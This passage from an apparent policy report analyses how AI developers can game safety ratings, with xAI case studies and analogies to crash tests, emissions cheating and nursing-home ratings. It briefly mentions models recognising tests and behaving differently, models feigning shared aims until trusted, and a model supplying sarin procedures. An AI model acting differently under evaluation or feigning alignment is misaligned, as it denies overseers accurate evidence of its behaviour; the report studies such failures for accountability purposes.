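Suppose the developer in the ten-practice example can also write a convincing document instead of adopting a practice, for 0.5, a quarter of the cost of the real practice. This cosmetic compliance passes the rater's check with probability p. On an announced criterion with a reward of 5, the real practice brings a profit of 5 − 2 = 3 and the document brings 5p − 0.5, so the document is the better choice when p exceeds 0.7. At a reward of 10, p has to exceed 0.85, because a developer that fails the check forfeits more.

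A secret sample makes faking more attractive. If the rater checks three of the ten practices at random and the reward is 10, a real practice brings an average profit of 3 − 2 = 1 and the document brings 3p − 0.5. Faking is now more profitable when p exceeds 0.5, because it still saves the developer 1.5 but each practice has only a 30% chance of being checked. At a reward of 5, the developer wouldn't really adopt any of the ten practices, but it would fake all ten if p exceeded a third. A rater that samples therefore needs checks that are harder to fool, or a penalty for companies it catches faking.

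If the rater relies on what companies publish about themselves, p may be close to 1 for any plausible claim that nobody contradicts. At p = 0.95, the reward would have to exceed 30, fifteen times the cost of the practice, before a company did better by being honest about an announced criterion. At that point, how much the rater discloses hardly matters, and it would gain more from better evidence.

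Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a rater can sometimes solve the problem by choosing criteria that are hard to fake together. Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. In one version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. A student who cares about just one mark does better by cheating or copying. But raising both marks by 2 points would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 20 minutes longer than studying.

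If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the overall grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies. If the test counts for 70% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.1 points and the student cheats. So the weights matter even when the criteria are good. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour to the mark they affect, the student could get the same marks from 24 minutes of each as from an hour of studying, and no choice of weights would make studying worthwhile.

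Kleinberg and Raghavan prove in general that a rater can get an agent to put effort into a practice only if no smaller amount of other effort would produce equally good evidence. When that condition holds, a simple weighted sum is enough, and the rater doesn't need to keep it secret.

For outside testing, a rater could give points both for the company's account in its system card and for the testers' own published report. Real testing improves both. To fake both, a company would have to write a misleading system card and find testers who will go along with it. That is harder than faking either alone, though a company with friendly testers might still manage it.

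This result and the case for a coin toss rest on different assumptions about what the rater knows, which is why they seem to conflict. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the rater knows how much each kind of effort improves each piece of evidence, so it can pick good weights and publish them. Ederer and colleagues assume that only the worker knows which task is easier, so the rater hides the weights to make up for what it doesn't know.

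Pass marks complicate this further. Kleinberg and Raghavan's agents always use all their effort to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who do only enough to be reasonably sure of passing, and who may not fully know the rule or which actions affect which results. A developer that only wants to avoid a failing grade is more like these agents.

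### When more people rely on the score

The more that depends on a rating, the more reason companies have to improve and to cheat. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can improve on that for show. When the stakes are low, a high score mostly reflects people's natural behaviour. As the stakes rise, the score reveals less about that behaviour and more about their ability to game the score.

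Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the score to a new audience can make it less informative for the existing one. If large customers began to choose AI suppliers by their safety grades, companies would have more reason to polish their documents, and a regulator who already used the grades might learn less from them.

Higher stakes don't always have this effect. *Stakes and Signals* uses a natural experiment in Brazil, where similar students took the same standardised test either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for them, or as the entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when admission was at stake, which suggests that wealthier students had prepared for the test. Yet the scores also predicted students' later performance at college better. The equivalent for AI developers would be that the companies that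 prepare hard for a rating are also the ones that manage risk well, but there is no evidence yet on whether this is true.

The form of the reward may also matter. Gans and Kominers argue in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* that making a measure harder to game can increase gaming if the score sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan. People trust the improved measure more, which makes a high score more valuable, and this can outweigh the added difficulty of gaming. They find that this never happens when the score only decides who gets a fixed number of places. An AI rating that people read as a league table is closer to the fixed-places case, but if an insurer based its premiums on the grades, the rating would set a price.

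### If the rater is wrong about costs or risk

The ten-practice example assumes the rater knows more than any real rater does. It knows that each practice costs 2 and that a good result is worth 5, so it can choose a list of seven practices and get the developer to adopt them all. If the real cost is 2.2, the developer adopts none of them. Announcing the three checks is much safer, because it works for any cost below 5. A rater that knows little about costs or the value of its grades therefore has a good reason to keep its list short.

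Companies also differ in their costs. Suppose each practice costs some of nine developers 1 and the others 2. At a reward of 5, the lower-cost companies each adopt all ten practices on the list of ten, and the others adopt none. With the list of seven, every company adopts all seven, for a total of 63. The longer list does better only if at least seven of the nine companies have the lower cost. For the same reason, Lazear concludes that exact requirements help students who find learning difficult. But a school can set different tests for different pupils, while a rater that wants to compare companies has to use one rubric.

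The practices also probably differ in value. Suppose that three of the ten each reduce risk by 20 units and the other seven by 5 each, for a total of 95. Announcing the three most valuable reduces risk by 60 units, even if the reward is low. If the rater instead announces three that are easy to check but among the weaker ones, the reduction is only 15. Some practices do little alone, such as outside testing at a company where nobody has the authority to delay a release. In that case, three practices out of ten might achieve almost nothing, and the rater has more reason to aim for the full list.

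All the calculations assume that the ten listed practices reduce risk. If three of them don't, a developer that adopts the whole list wastes 6 of the 20 it spends, and the rater will overstate how much safer it has become. Keeping the sample secret doesn't correct this mistake, and keeping the standard secret makes it harder to find. When the standard is public, developers and independent researchers can show the rater which practices don't work.

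## How can a developer raise its score without reducing risk?

A developer can raise its score without reducing risk by disclosing a bad practice instead of changing it, meeting a criterion in form only, or making a promise that earns points and then breaking it. It can also tune a model to a known test, or get help with the wording from someone who knows the rubric. The raters themselves have pointed out several of these loopholes.

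Some of these routes have real examples, while others are hypothetical. Even in the real examples, public documents show what a company did but seldom why. Readers are as badly informed when a company makes a sincere promise and drops it a year later as when it never meant to keep it.

| Criterion | Cheap way to meet it | What an outsider might notice | Real case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose what data workers earn | Publish a low wage without raising it | New information, same practice | Hypothetical |
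| Set limits on dangerous capabilities, and use outside auditors | Set limits too high, or pick auditors who depend on the company | No model ever reaches the limit, or the auditor has ties to the company | Critics dispute one of xAI's limits. The auditor example is hypothetical |
| Promise to share test results or stay below a limit | Break or withdraw the promise later | A missing document, a result over the limit, or changed text | xAI, though the wording of one promise leaves room for argument |
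| Do well on public safety tests | Prepare the model for those tests | Good results but bad behaviour in ordinary use | Possible, with no proven case here |
| Publish a framework that satisfies the rater's checklist | Get the wording from the rater or a template | Text that scores well, with no sign of the practice | SaferAI helped G42, but nothing shows that the result was cosmetic |

### A wage of one cent an hour

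In the 2023 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company earns a point for disclosing what it pays the people who produce its training data. A developer that disclosed paying one cent an hour would get the point, while one that paid $20 an hour without publishing the figure would not. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses this example to warn against reading the scores as a measure of responsibility. Bommasani and colleagues add that their approach could encourage companies to disclose information for show without trying to improve how they operate.

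Bommasani and colleagues also gave points to developers that explicitly said they don't share a piece of information. They list this as a way to game the index, since a company could gain points by stating that it keeps something private and giving a reason. But in its GPT-4 report, OpenAI openly declined to give the model's size, the hardware and computing power it had used, or how it had built the training data, and it scored only 20% on data and 14% on computing power. A blanket refusal evidently didn't earn all the points.

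A developer could also look for indicators that require very little new information. The scorers usually rounded half-points up and gave companies the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Bommasani and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that added information is a first step, because it lets other people judge the practice itself. For example, a company that published a wage of one cent an hour would get the point, but it would probably also be widely criticized for the wage.

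Other raters that rely on public documents have the same difficulty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies using only what the companies had published, and note that companies "themselves control their scores" under this method. On the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to obtain the model, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have kept quiet for security reasons. A company with good defences could raise its score by describing them, without making its weights any safer.

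### Limits that no model reaches

SaferAI gives credit for the processes a framework describes, whether or not they work. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also commit to outside audits but choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. SaferAI can't detect either problem with its method, because that would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

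Suppose two developers use Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. One sets the threshold at 30%, or 12 challenges, and the other at 90%, or 36. A model that solves 17 challenges triggers the safeguards at the first developer but not at the second. A scorer who checks only whether each developer has a measurable threshold would give both the same credit.

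Stelling and colleagues don't accuse any company of setting its limits high on purpose, and people may disagree about what is too high. One disputed limit is in the framework that xAI (2025) published in August, which allows xAI to deploy a model that lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a public test of honesty under pressure. xAI uses this limit for the risk of losing control of a model. A post on the AI Lab Watch blog, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that 50% is far too high and that MASK has almost nothing to do with that risk.

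Stelling and colleagues gave xAI and Anthropic the same score, 21%, for risk analysis and evaluation. That score covers many criteria besides this limit, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell how demanding either company's limits are.

Claims about outside testing can be equally hard to judge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model was worse at hacking than a human professional in third-party tests. According to AI Lab Watch, the first version of the card named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the tester. xAI removed the name a day or two later but left the card's date unchanged. AI Lab Watch doesn't know why, and there may be an innocent reason. But without the name, readers can't judge whether the tester is independent or ask it to confirm the result.

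The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to outside testers. The answers could show that a tester is not independent, but they come from the companies themselves.

### The missing card and the dropped limits

Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of a company that didn't follow through on its commitments. They say its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that xAI had released its latest model without a system card. The missing card didn't affect xAI's score of 16%, because Stelling and colleagues grade only the text of a framework.

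It is debatable how firm xAI's commitment was. When Grok 4 came out, xAI had published only a draft framework, dated 20 February. The draft listed benchmark results among the information xAI "may publish" and said the framework would apply to models "not currently in development" (xAI, 2025). This wording makes it harder to show that xAI broke its word.

xAI published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, more than a month after the release. The card doesn't explain the delay. The final framework has the same date, although xAI had planned to replace the draft within three months.

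The final version also omits all the limits that xAI's draft proposed for a model's scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. The draft gave example figures for these capability limits, and xAI meant to settle the figures later. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and xAI's card shows that it exceeded the biology limits too.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Reference score in the draft | Grok 4 |
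|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory skills) | 15% | 35.4%, best models in January 2025 | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biological knowledge) | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | 87% |
| BioLP-bench (finding errors in lab protocols) | 20% | 38.4%, human experts | 47% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 35%, leading model in 2024 | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | 79% |

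The comparison may be unfair to xAI. xAI ran these tests with Grok 4's safeguards removed, but the limits in the draft may have been for a model with its safeguards on, an ambiguity AI Lab Watch notes. It seems more likely that the limits assumed safeguards, because existing models' reference scores already exceeded four of the five, and xAI had little reason to propose limits on raw ability that GPT-4 would have failed.

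xAI also added a limit. Under the final framework, it can deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This limits what users can get out of the model instead of what the model knows, and it may be a reasonable replacement for the biology limits. There is no replacement for the hacking limits. xAI relies on the model's refusal of clearly criminal requests, and justifies this by the outside tests that found its models weaker than human professionals. A rater who had given credit for the draft's hacking limits would have to read the framework again to notice that they had gone.

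### Practising for a public test

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can run, so a developer can prepare a model for it. The developer could train the model on the questions or close copies, or adjust the model's instructions until the score improves. In the Future of Life Institute's index, four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of public benchmarks. If a reviewer weighted all nine equally, a company that rose from C to B on those four would gain 0.44 grade points in that domain and 0.07 overall.

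A model's score on MASK can improve without the model becoming more honest. In one of the questions, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when someone asks the same thing neutrally. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies. AI Lab Watch reports that Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in 14%, and avoided the question in 23%. If it had avoided the question instead of lying in another 14% of cases, its lying rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points to 49%, which meets the limit xAI later set, and it would have given no more honest answers than before.

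Grok 4's rate of lying was 43%. xAI reports that it reduced lying by instructing the model to be honest. The instruction was part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. xAI doesn't give the rate without it, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4 would have met the limit anyway. The instruction might be a way to pass the test, but it might also be an ordinary safeguard, since xAI kept it in the released model. It lowers the risk only if it makes the model more honest in situations that don't resemble the test.

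Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. xAI acknowledges in its framework that a model may change its behaviour when it does so. AI Lab Watch argues that such benchmarks can't distinguish a model that shares its developer's aims from one that pretends to share them until the developer trusts it.

A safety score can even rise without any safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that results on many of these benchmarks rose strongly with capability. They called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". For example, a more capable model would do better on a truthfulness test made up of factual questions because it knows more, though it might lie just as readily. Ren also led the team behind MASK, which avoids this problem by comparing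 a model's statements with its apparent beliefs. *Safetywashing* covers models from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different for current ones.

None of this proves that a company has tuned a model to a safety benchmark, and some published results have become worse. On AgentHarm, which measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks, xAI reported a rate of 14% for Grok 4, and its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports 30%. On AgentDojo, which measures how often planted instructions hijack a model, the rate rose from 2% to 33%. xAI may have run the tests differently the second time, but a company that cared only about good scores probably wouldn't have published these figures.

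A gap between test results and ordinary use is a more telling sign. On xAI's own test set, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when users tried to trick it. About a week after xAI published this result, AI Lab Watch asked Grok 4 for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, and the model complied, though it later stopped doing so. The results may differ because the requests in xAI's test set showed a clear intent to do harm, while this one stated no intent.

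### When the rater helps with the wording

Any company can read SaferAI's checklists, but G42, whose framework came third, also had SaferAI's help in writing it.

A charitable reading is that G42 used expert advice to make better commitments, as raters hope companies will. SaferAI also publishes suggestions for all twelve companies. A sceptic would say that SaferAI graded text it had helped to write, and that an adviser who knows the checklist can supply phrases that score well whatever happens inside the company. SaferAI can't tell which reading is right from the text alone. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate G42, so its index can't be used as a check.

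The breakdown of G42's score offers some support for both better practice and gaming. G42 was within three points of the median on risk identification, analysis and treatment, but scored 38% on governance, where the median was 20%. Governance accounts for more than three-quarters of its lead over a company with median scores throughout. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, so an adviser could most easily help in this area. But a company can also describe governance committees and audits that outsiders never see at work.

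However, G42's 24% is a low score for a text written only to please the scorer. A company could get more than twice that by copying its peers' best commitments. Perhaps SaferAI played only a small part in the drafting, or G42 refused to promise what it didn't intend to do.

A company without such an adviser can use a template. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is an example framework for an imaginary developer, with sample wording and sections to fill in. METR based it mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and released it into the public domain, so any company may copy it. It could save honest and dishonest companies alike weeks of drafting.

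### What a written promise is worth

Even a promise made only for reputation has some value, because other people can check whether the developer keeps it. The week after xAI published its final framework, it announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose dishonesty rate on MASK was 71.9%. The framework's limit was 50%. AI Lab Watch found the breach by comparing the model's card with the framework. Drew also reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

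xAI defended the release in the card. It said that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that people were unlikely to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern for the time being. As AI Lab Watch points out, the limit in the framework doesn't depend on a model's capabilities or its intended use. When AI Lab Watch republished its post a week later, it said that xAI hadn't replied.

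AI Lab Watch considers xAI's limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety, but this limit let outsiders check whether the company keeps its commitments. They could do so only because xAI also published the result that exceeded the limit.

When companies publish their promises, outsiders can also see when they weaken them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and its reviewers criticised them for it. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a sensible revision from a weaker commitment unless the company lists its changes and explains them.

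xAI has published more documents since the dispute, including xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. In December, xAI (2025) issued a new framework that it says complies with California's law, which can fine a developer for violating its own framework. The timing suggests that the law had at least as much to do with this as the criticism. More documents don't necessarily mean more control over releases. From evidence up to early June 2026, the Future of Life Institute concluded that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach of its limits to the decision to deploy a model.

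The prospect of enforcement may also lead companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability. A developer that replaces "we will" with "we may consider" loses points with SaferAI but becomes harder to accuse of breaking a promise. A company that fears a fine more than a low score therefore has good reason to choose the weaker wording.

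## What happened when the criteria for cars and nursing homes were public?

Public criteria made cars safer in crashes because carmakers could do well only by building stronger cars. At first, though, some strengthened only the side that the test hit. Public criteria worked less well where companies could tune a product to a fixed test or report their own results. European cars burned far more fuel on the road than in the official laboratory test. American nursing homes reported more staff than their payroll records later showed, although their inspection ratings still give some indication of which homes are safer.

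### A crash test aimed at one corner

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by American insurers, crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 1995 it introduced a frontal test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Fewer than 20% of the vehicles it tested then earned a good rating, and by 2012 virtually all did, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. By that point the test was of little use for comparing new cars.

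IIHS therefore added a harder test in 2012, in which 25% of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) explains that this imitates a front corner striking a tree, a pole or another vehicle. The barrier misses the car's main front structure, so more of the force reaches the space where the driver sits. The rating depends on how well that space keeps its shape, the forces a dummy records, and how well the belts and airbags control the dummy's movement.

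IIHS publishes how it runs and scores the test, so manufacturers could design for it. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Most often the manufacturers strengthened the occupant compartment, for example by using a different material or adding a few millimetres of thickness. Though made for the test, these changes also protect a driver who hits a tree. A carmaker would struggle to fake them because IIHS runs the crash tests itself.

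### The passenger's side

The test covered only the driver's side. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS*, describe IIHS's passenger-side tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good driver-side rating. "Intrusion" in the table is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side result | What IIHS found |
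|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Little difference between the two sides |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | The structure held equally well, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion, although the two sides looked alike |
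| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the pillar holding the door tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Calling this gaming would be harsh. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, because every car on the road has a driver and many have no passenger. Part of the difference also comes from the supports for the steering wheel and pedals, which brace the driver's side. And the extra protection for drivers was real. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and a buyer who saw a "good" rating could not tell that it applied only to the driver's seat.

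A second check suggests that the choice of test made the difference. IIHS also ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating, though the RAV4 did not protect its passenger in the 25% test. IIHS points out that carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left run the older test on that side of the car. Only IIHS ran the 25% test, and no one had run it on the passenger side before. Two cars are a small sample, but the result fits the theory that carmakers put their effort into whatever raters measure.

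IIHS responded by publishing another criterion. From 2017 it rated the passenger side too, and a car needed a good or acceptable result there to win the top award for 2018. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that ten midsize cars earned a good rating in the first round. None of the cars in that round had a marginal or poor structure on the passenger side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). The new test can't explain all of the improvement, because the earlier results were for small SUVs. Carmakers had also had only 16 months since those results, a short time to redesign a car.

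### Fewer deaths in the better cars

A good crash rating means little unless people die less often in the cars that have it. In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) compared driver death rates in cars with different ratings. They divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-recorded crashes, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

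Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% could be due to chance. Nearly all of the benefit comes from reaching "acceptable". If 1,000 drivers died in poor cars, about 890 would die in the same crashes in acceptable cars and 880 in good ones.

The estimate covers all frontal crashes, including many that don't resemble the test, so the benefit in small-overlap crashes alone may be larger. But some of the benefit may come from other safety improvements in cars with good ratings, or from more careful drivers choosing those cars. IIHS is also judging its own programme, since its *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) identifies Teoh as the institute's director of statistical services.

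The evidence for the side-impact test is stronger. *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes* examined deaths from 2000 to 2009 and found that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in left-side crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. It included only cars with side airbags for both head and torso, so the presence of airbags doesn't explain the gap.

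Public pass marks have a drawback even here, because a carmaker that stops at the boundary leaves out some protection. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world* examined the raw measurements behind the ratings. On most of them, at least three-quarters of the cars were already in the "good" range, yet the measurements were still associated with drivers' risk of death. The study suggests that IIHS could demand more.

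### Cars tuned to a laboratory drive

Emissions tests show what can go wrong when a physical test is public, never changes and barely resembles ordinary use. They are a legal requirement rather than a rating, but carmakers likewise knew in advance how their cars would be tested. Until 2017, a new car model in the European Union had to pass the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted about 20 minutes. The car ran on rollers in a laboratory at a mild temperature, accelerated gently, and followed the same sequence of speeds every time.

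A manufacturer could prepare a car for this test without breaking any rule. It could fit tyres with low rolling resistance, leave off heavy optional equipment, start with a full battery and tune the engine to be efficient at the speeds in the sequence. Little of this helped a customer who drove on a motorway in winter with the heating on.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official fuel consumption with what drivers recorded. It estimated that real consumption exceeded the official figure by under 10% for cars sold in 2001 and by about 40% by the mid-2010s. The growth of this gap matters more than the gap itself, because it means some of the progress in the official figures never happened. Suppose a typical car's official consumption fell from 7 litres per 100 kilometres to 5, an improvement of 29%. With a gap of 10% at the start and 40%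 at the end, real consumption fell only from 7.7 litres to 7, or 9%.

Volkswagen went further and cheated. Software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it. On the road, the cars emitted many times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Researchers in the United States noticed the discrepancy when they used portable instruments to measure emissions on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. It had sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

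Since 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments on board. Traffic, weather and route vary, so carmakers can't tune the engine to one sequence of speeds, and it is harder to write software that recognises the test. Emissions of nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars fell sharply. The rules for the road test are also public, so carmakers know the standard but not the exact drive.

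The road test sets limits for pollutants but not fuel consumption. For fuel, the EU only replaced the old laboratory cycle with a longer, more demanding one. The gap between official and real consumption shrank at first, but the International Council on Clean Transportation has since found it growing again.

### How a nursing home gets five stars

Since 2008, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer people, has given every nursing home between one and five stars. The rating has three parts. The first is based on inspections, held about once a year, that check the home against federal standards. The second measures how many hours nurses and assistants work per resident. The third covers residents' health, such as how many have pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position. For the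 first decade, the staffing and health measures both relied on data the homes reported themselves.

CMS publishes the formula for nursing homes' overall star ratings. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains that the overall rating starts with the inspection stars. A home gains a star for each self-reported part rated five stars and loses one for each rated one star. In 2009, one home had four stars from its inspectors but three overall because its quality measures earned only one star. That July, it reported slightly better quality measures, enough for two stars, and its overall rating rose to four without a new inspection.

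A home with three stars from its inspectors can reach five through its own reports, while a home with one star from them can't get above two. Homes in the middle therefore have the most to gain. Han and colleagues found that Californian homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, compared with $16.88 for homes with five. That difference is about $235,000 a year for a home with 100 residents. Better homes may be more profitable for other reasons, but customers do respond to the stars. After CMS introduced them, the market share of one-star homes fell by 8% and that of five-star homes rose by more than 6%.

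### Better care or better reports?

Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40% to 60%, and the share with that many overall rose from 35% to 55%. Inspection stars didn't improve. This is weaker evidence of inflation than it seems, because CMS awards inspection stars by ranking the homes in each state against each other. Even if every home had improved, the distribution of inspection stars would have stayed much the same.

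Han and colleagues have better evidence. They argue that a home that reports better care because it provides better care should usually do well at its next inspection too. But the correlation between self-reported stars and the following year's inspection stars was slightly negative, at −0.09. They also compared both kinds of stars with patients' complaints to the state. Among homes with the same overall rating, the number of complaints tended to differ with the number of inspection stars. Among homes with the same inspection rating, complaints did not differ significantly with the extra stars from self-reports, except in one comparison of homes with four inspection stars.

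The inspectors' star ratings predicted complaints, but the homes' own reports mostly didn't. The test favours the inspectors, though, because CMS already factors some complaints into the inspection rating. Han and colleagues also gave a complaint about dirty rooms the same weight as one about a serious medical mistake.

To estimate how many nursing homes had inflated their ratings, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, first picked out a group that seemed honest because its members hadn't gained stars from self-reports and had fewer complaints than usual. They used a statistical model of this group to predict the highest rating that each of the other homes could plausibly have, given characteristics such as its size and ownership. They counted homes above their predicted maximum as likely inflators. They estimated that these made up 6% to 8.5% of the suspect homes, and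 the share of all homes must be lower. The method can't detect small exaggerations or prove that any particular home lied.

Hospital records give a more direct check. When a resident goes to hospital after a bad fall, the home should report the fall. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* identified 98,669 such hospital stays and found that homes had reported only 60% of the falls. They had reported 68% of serious pressure ulcers. Poor record-keeping probably explains some of the missing cases, but even unintentional omissions mislead people who read the ratings. A home that reports three of its five serious falls looks safer than one that had four and reported them all.

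### The care that nobody published

Homes can also raise a published score by moving effort away from care that the score leaves out. Before the star ratings, CMS ran the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, which from 2002 published a few measures of residents' health for each home. One was the share of residents who need help with daily activities such as dressing. Inspectors still checked about 190 aspects of each home, most of which the programme didn't publish in this simple form.

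*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on the published aspects of quality and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources. They seem to have shifted existing resources toward the published aspects, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts.

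Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that non-profit nursing homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, even though they have no owners to profit from a better score. She examined 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. The programme began in six states that April and in the rest of the country later, so she could compare homes in the programme with homes not yet in it. Non-profits that depended more on donations did worse on the unpublished aspects.

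Lu doesn't conclude that overall care got worse. If the published measures are the ones that matter most to residents' health, moving staff towards them may have helped. The scores alone don't show whether care got better or worse overall, because nobody knows how the harm from a worse result on one aspect compares with the benefit of a better result on another.

*Does information matter*, another study of the same programme, used data from 1999 to 2005 and found that publication generally had little to do with the quality of care or customers' choices, although homes with more competitors improved more than others. Lu, by contrast, found that customers became sensitive to the published scores.

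### From the homes' own count to the payroll

Until 2018, each nursing home told CMS how many staff it had in the two weeks before an inspection, and CMS didn't check. Since then, CMS has calculated the staffing stars from daily payroll records. The change is an unusually clear test of self-reported evidence, because the homes and the rating's purpose stayed the same while the source of the evidence changed.

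KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes. Staffing was lower under the new method at seven in ten homes, and the average decrease was 12%. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that researchers at Harvard and Vanderbilt found the same proportion in a full year of records from 15,399 homes, with the largest discrepancies at for-profit homes.

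The seven in ten homes may not all have lied. CMS objected that the two methods cover different periods and count hours differently. Many homes also do have more staff around an inspection. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that on the day of the strongest response, the average home added about 10 hours of nurses' work and nearly 7 hours of assistants' work. Around the inspection, homes also admitted up to 9% fewer patients a day and sent up to 4% more away temporarily, mostly to hospital, which left more staff for those who remained. Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspection ended. Inspections are supposed to be unannounced, but homes could sometimes guess when one was due. A home's report for those two weeks could therefore be accurate and still overstate its usual staffing.

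The payroll records also showed daily staffing gaps that averages hide. In the last three months of 2017, a quarter of homes had at least one day without a registered nurse at work. In July 2018, CMS cut 1,387 of 15,616 homes to one star for staffing because they had gone seven or more days without a registered nurse or because their data were missing or unverifiable. KFF Health News found that this also lowered the overall rating of roughly half of those homes.

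But better evidence didn't lower every inflated rating. CMS awarded staffing stars by comparing homes with each other, so a home whose recorded staffing fell by 12% kept its stars if its competitors' staffing fell by as much. A home in Ithaca, New York, had four stars for staffing even though it had one assistant for every 18 residents on its worst day. Its payroll matched its earlier reports, so the problem was that the rating averaged good and bad days together.

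CMS later added a measure of staff turnover, also taken from payroll data. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* points out that even this measure misses a growing number of short-term workers.

### Signs of real improvement

The ratings also did some good. Lu (2023), in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, told a Senate committee that public information had motivated homes to improve, and cited research showing that the stars led homes in competitive markets to raise their standards. A study reported by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found that many homes with rising self-reported scores were genuinely trying to provide better care. *Under pressure* (2019), however, examined why care hadn't improved, and found little evidence that homes had hired too few people or hired ineffectively. It calls false reporting "a strong possibility" but has no direct proof.

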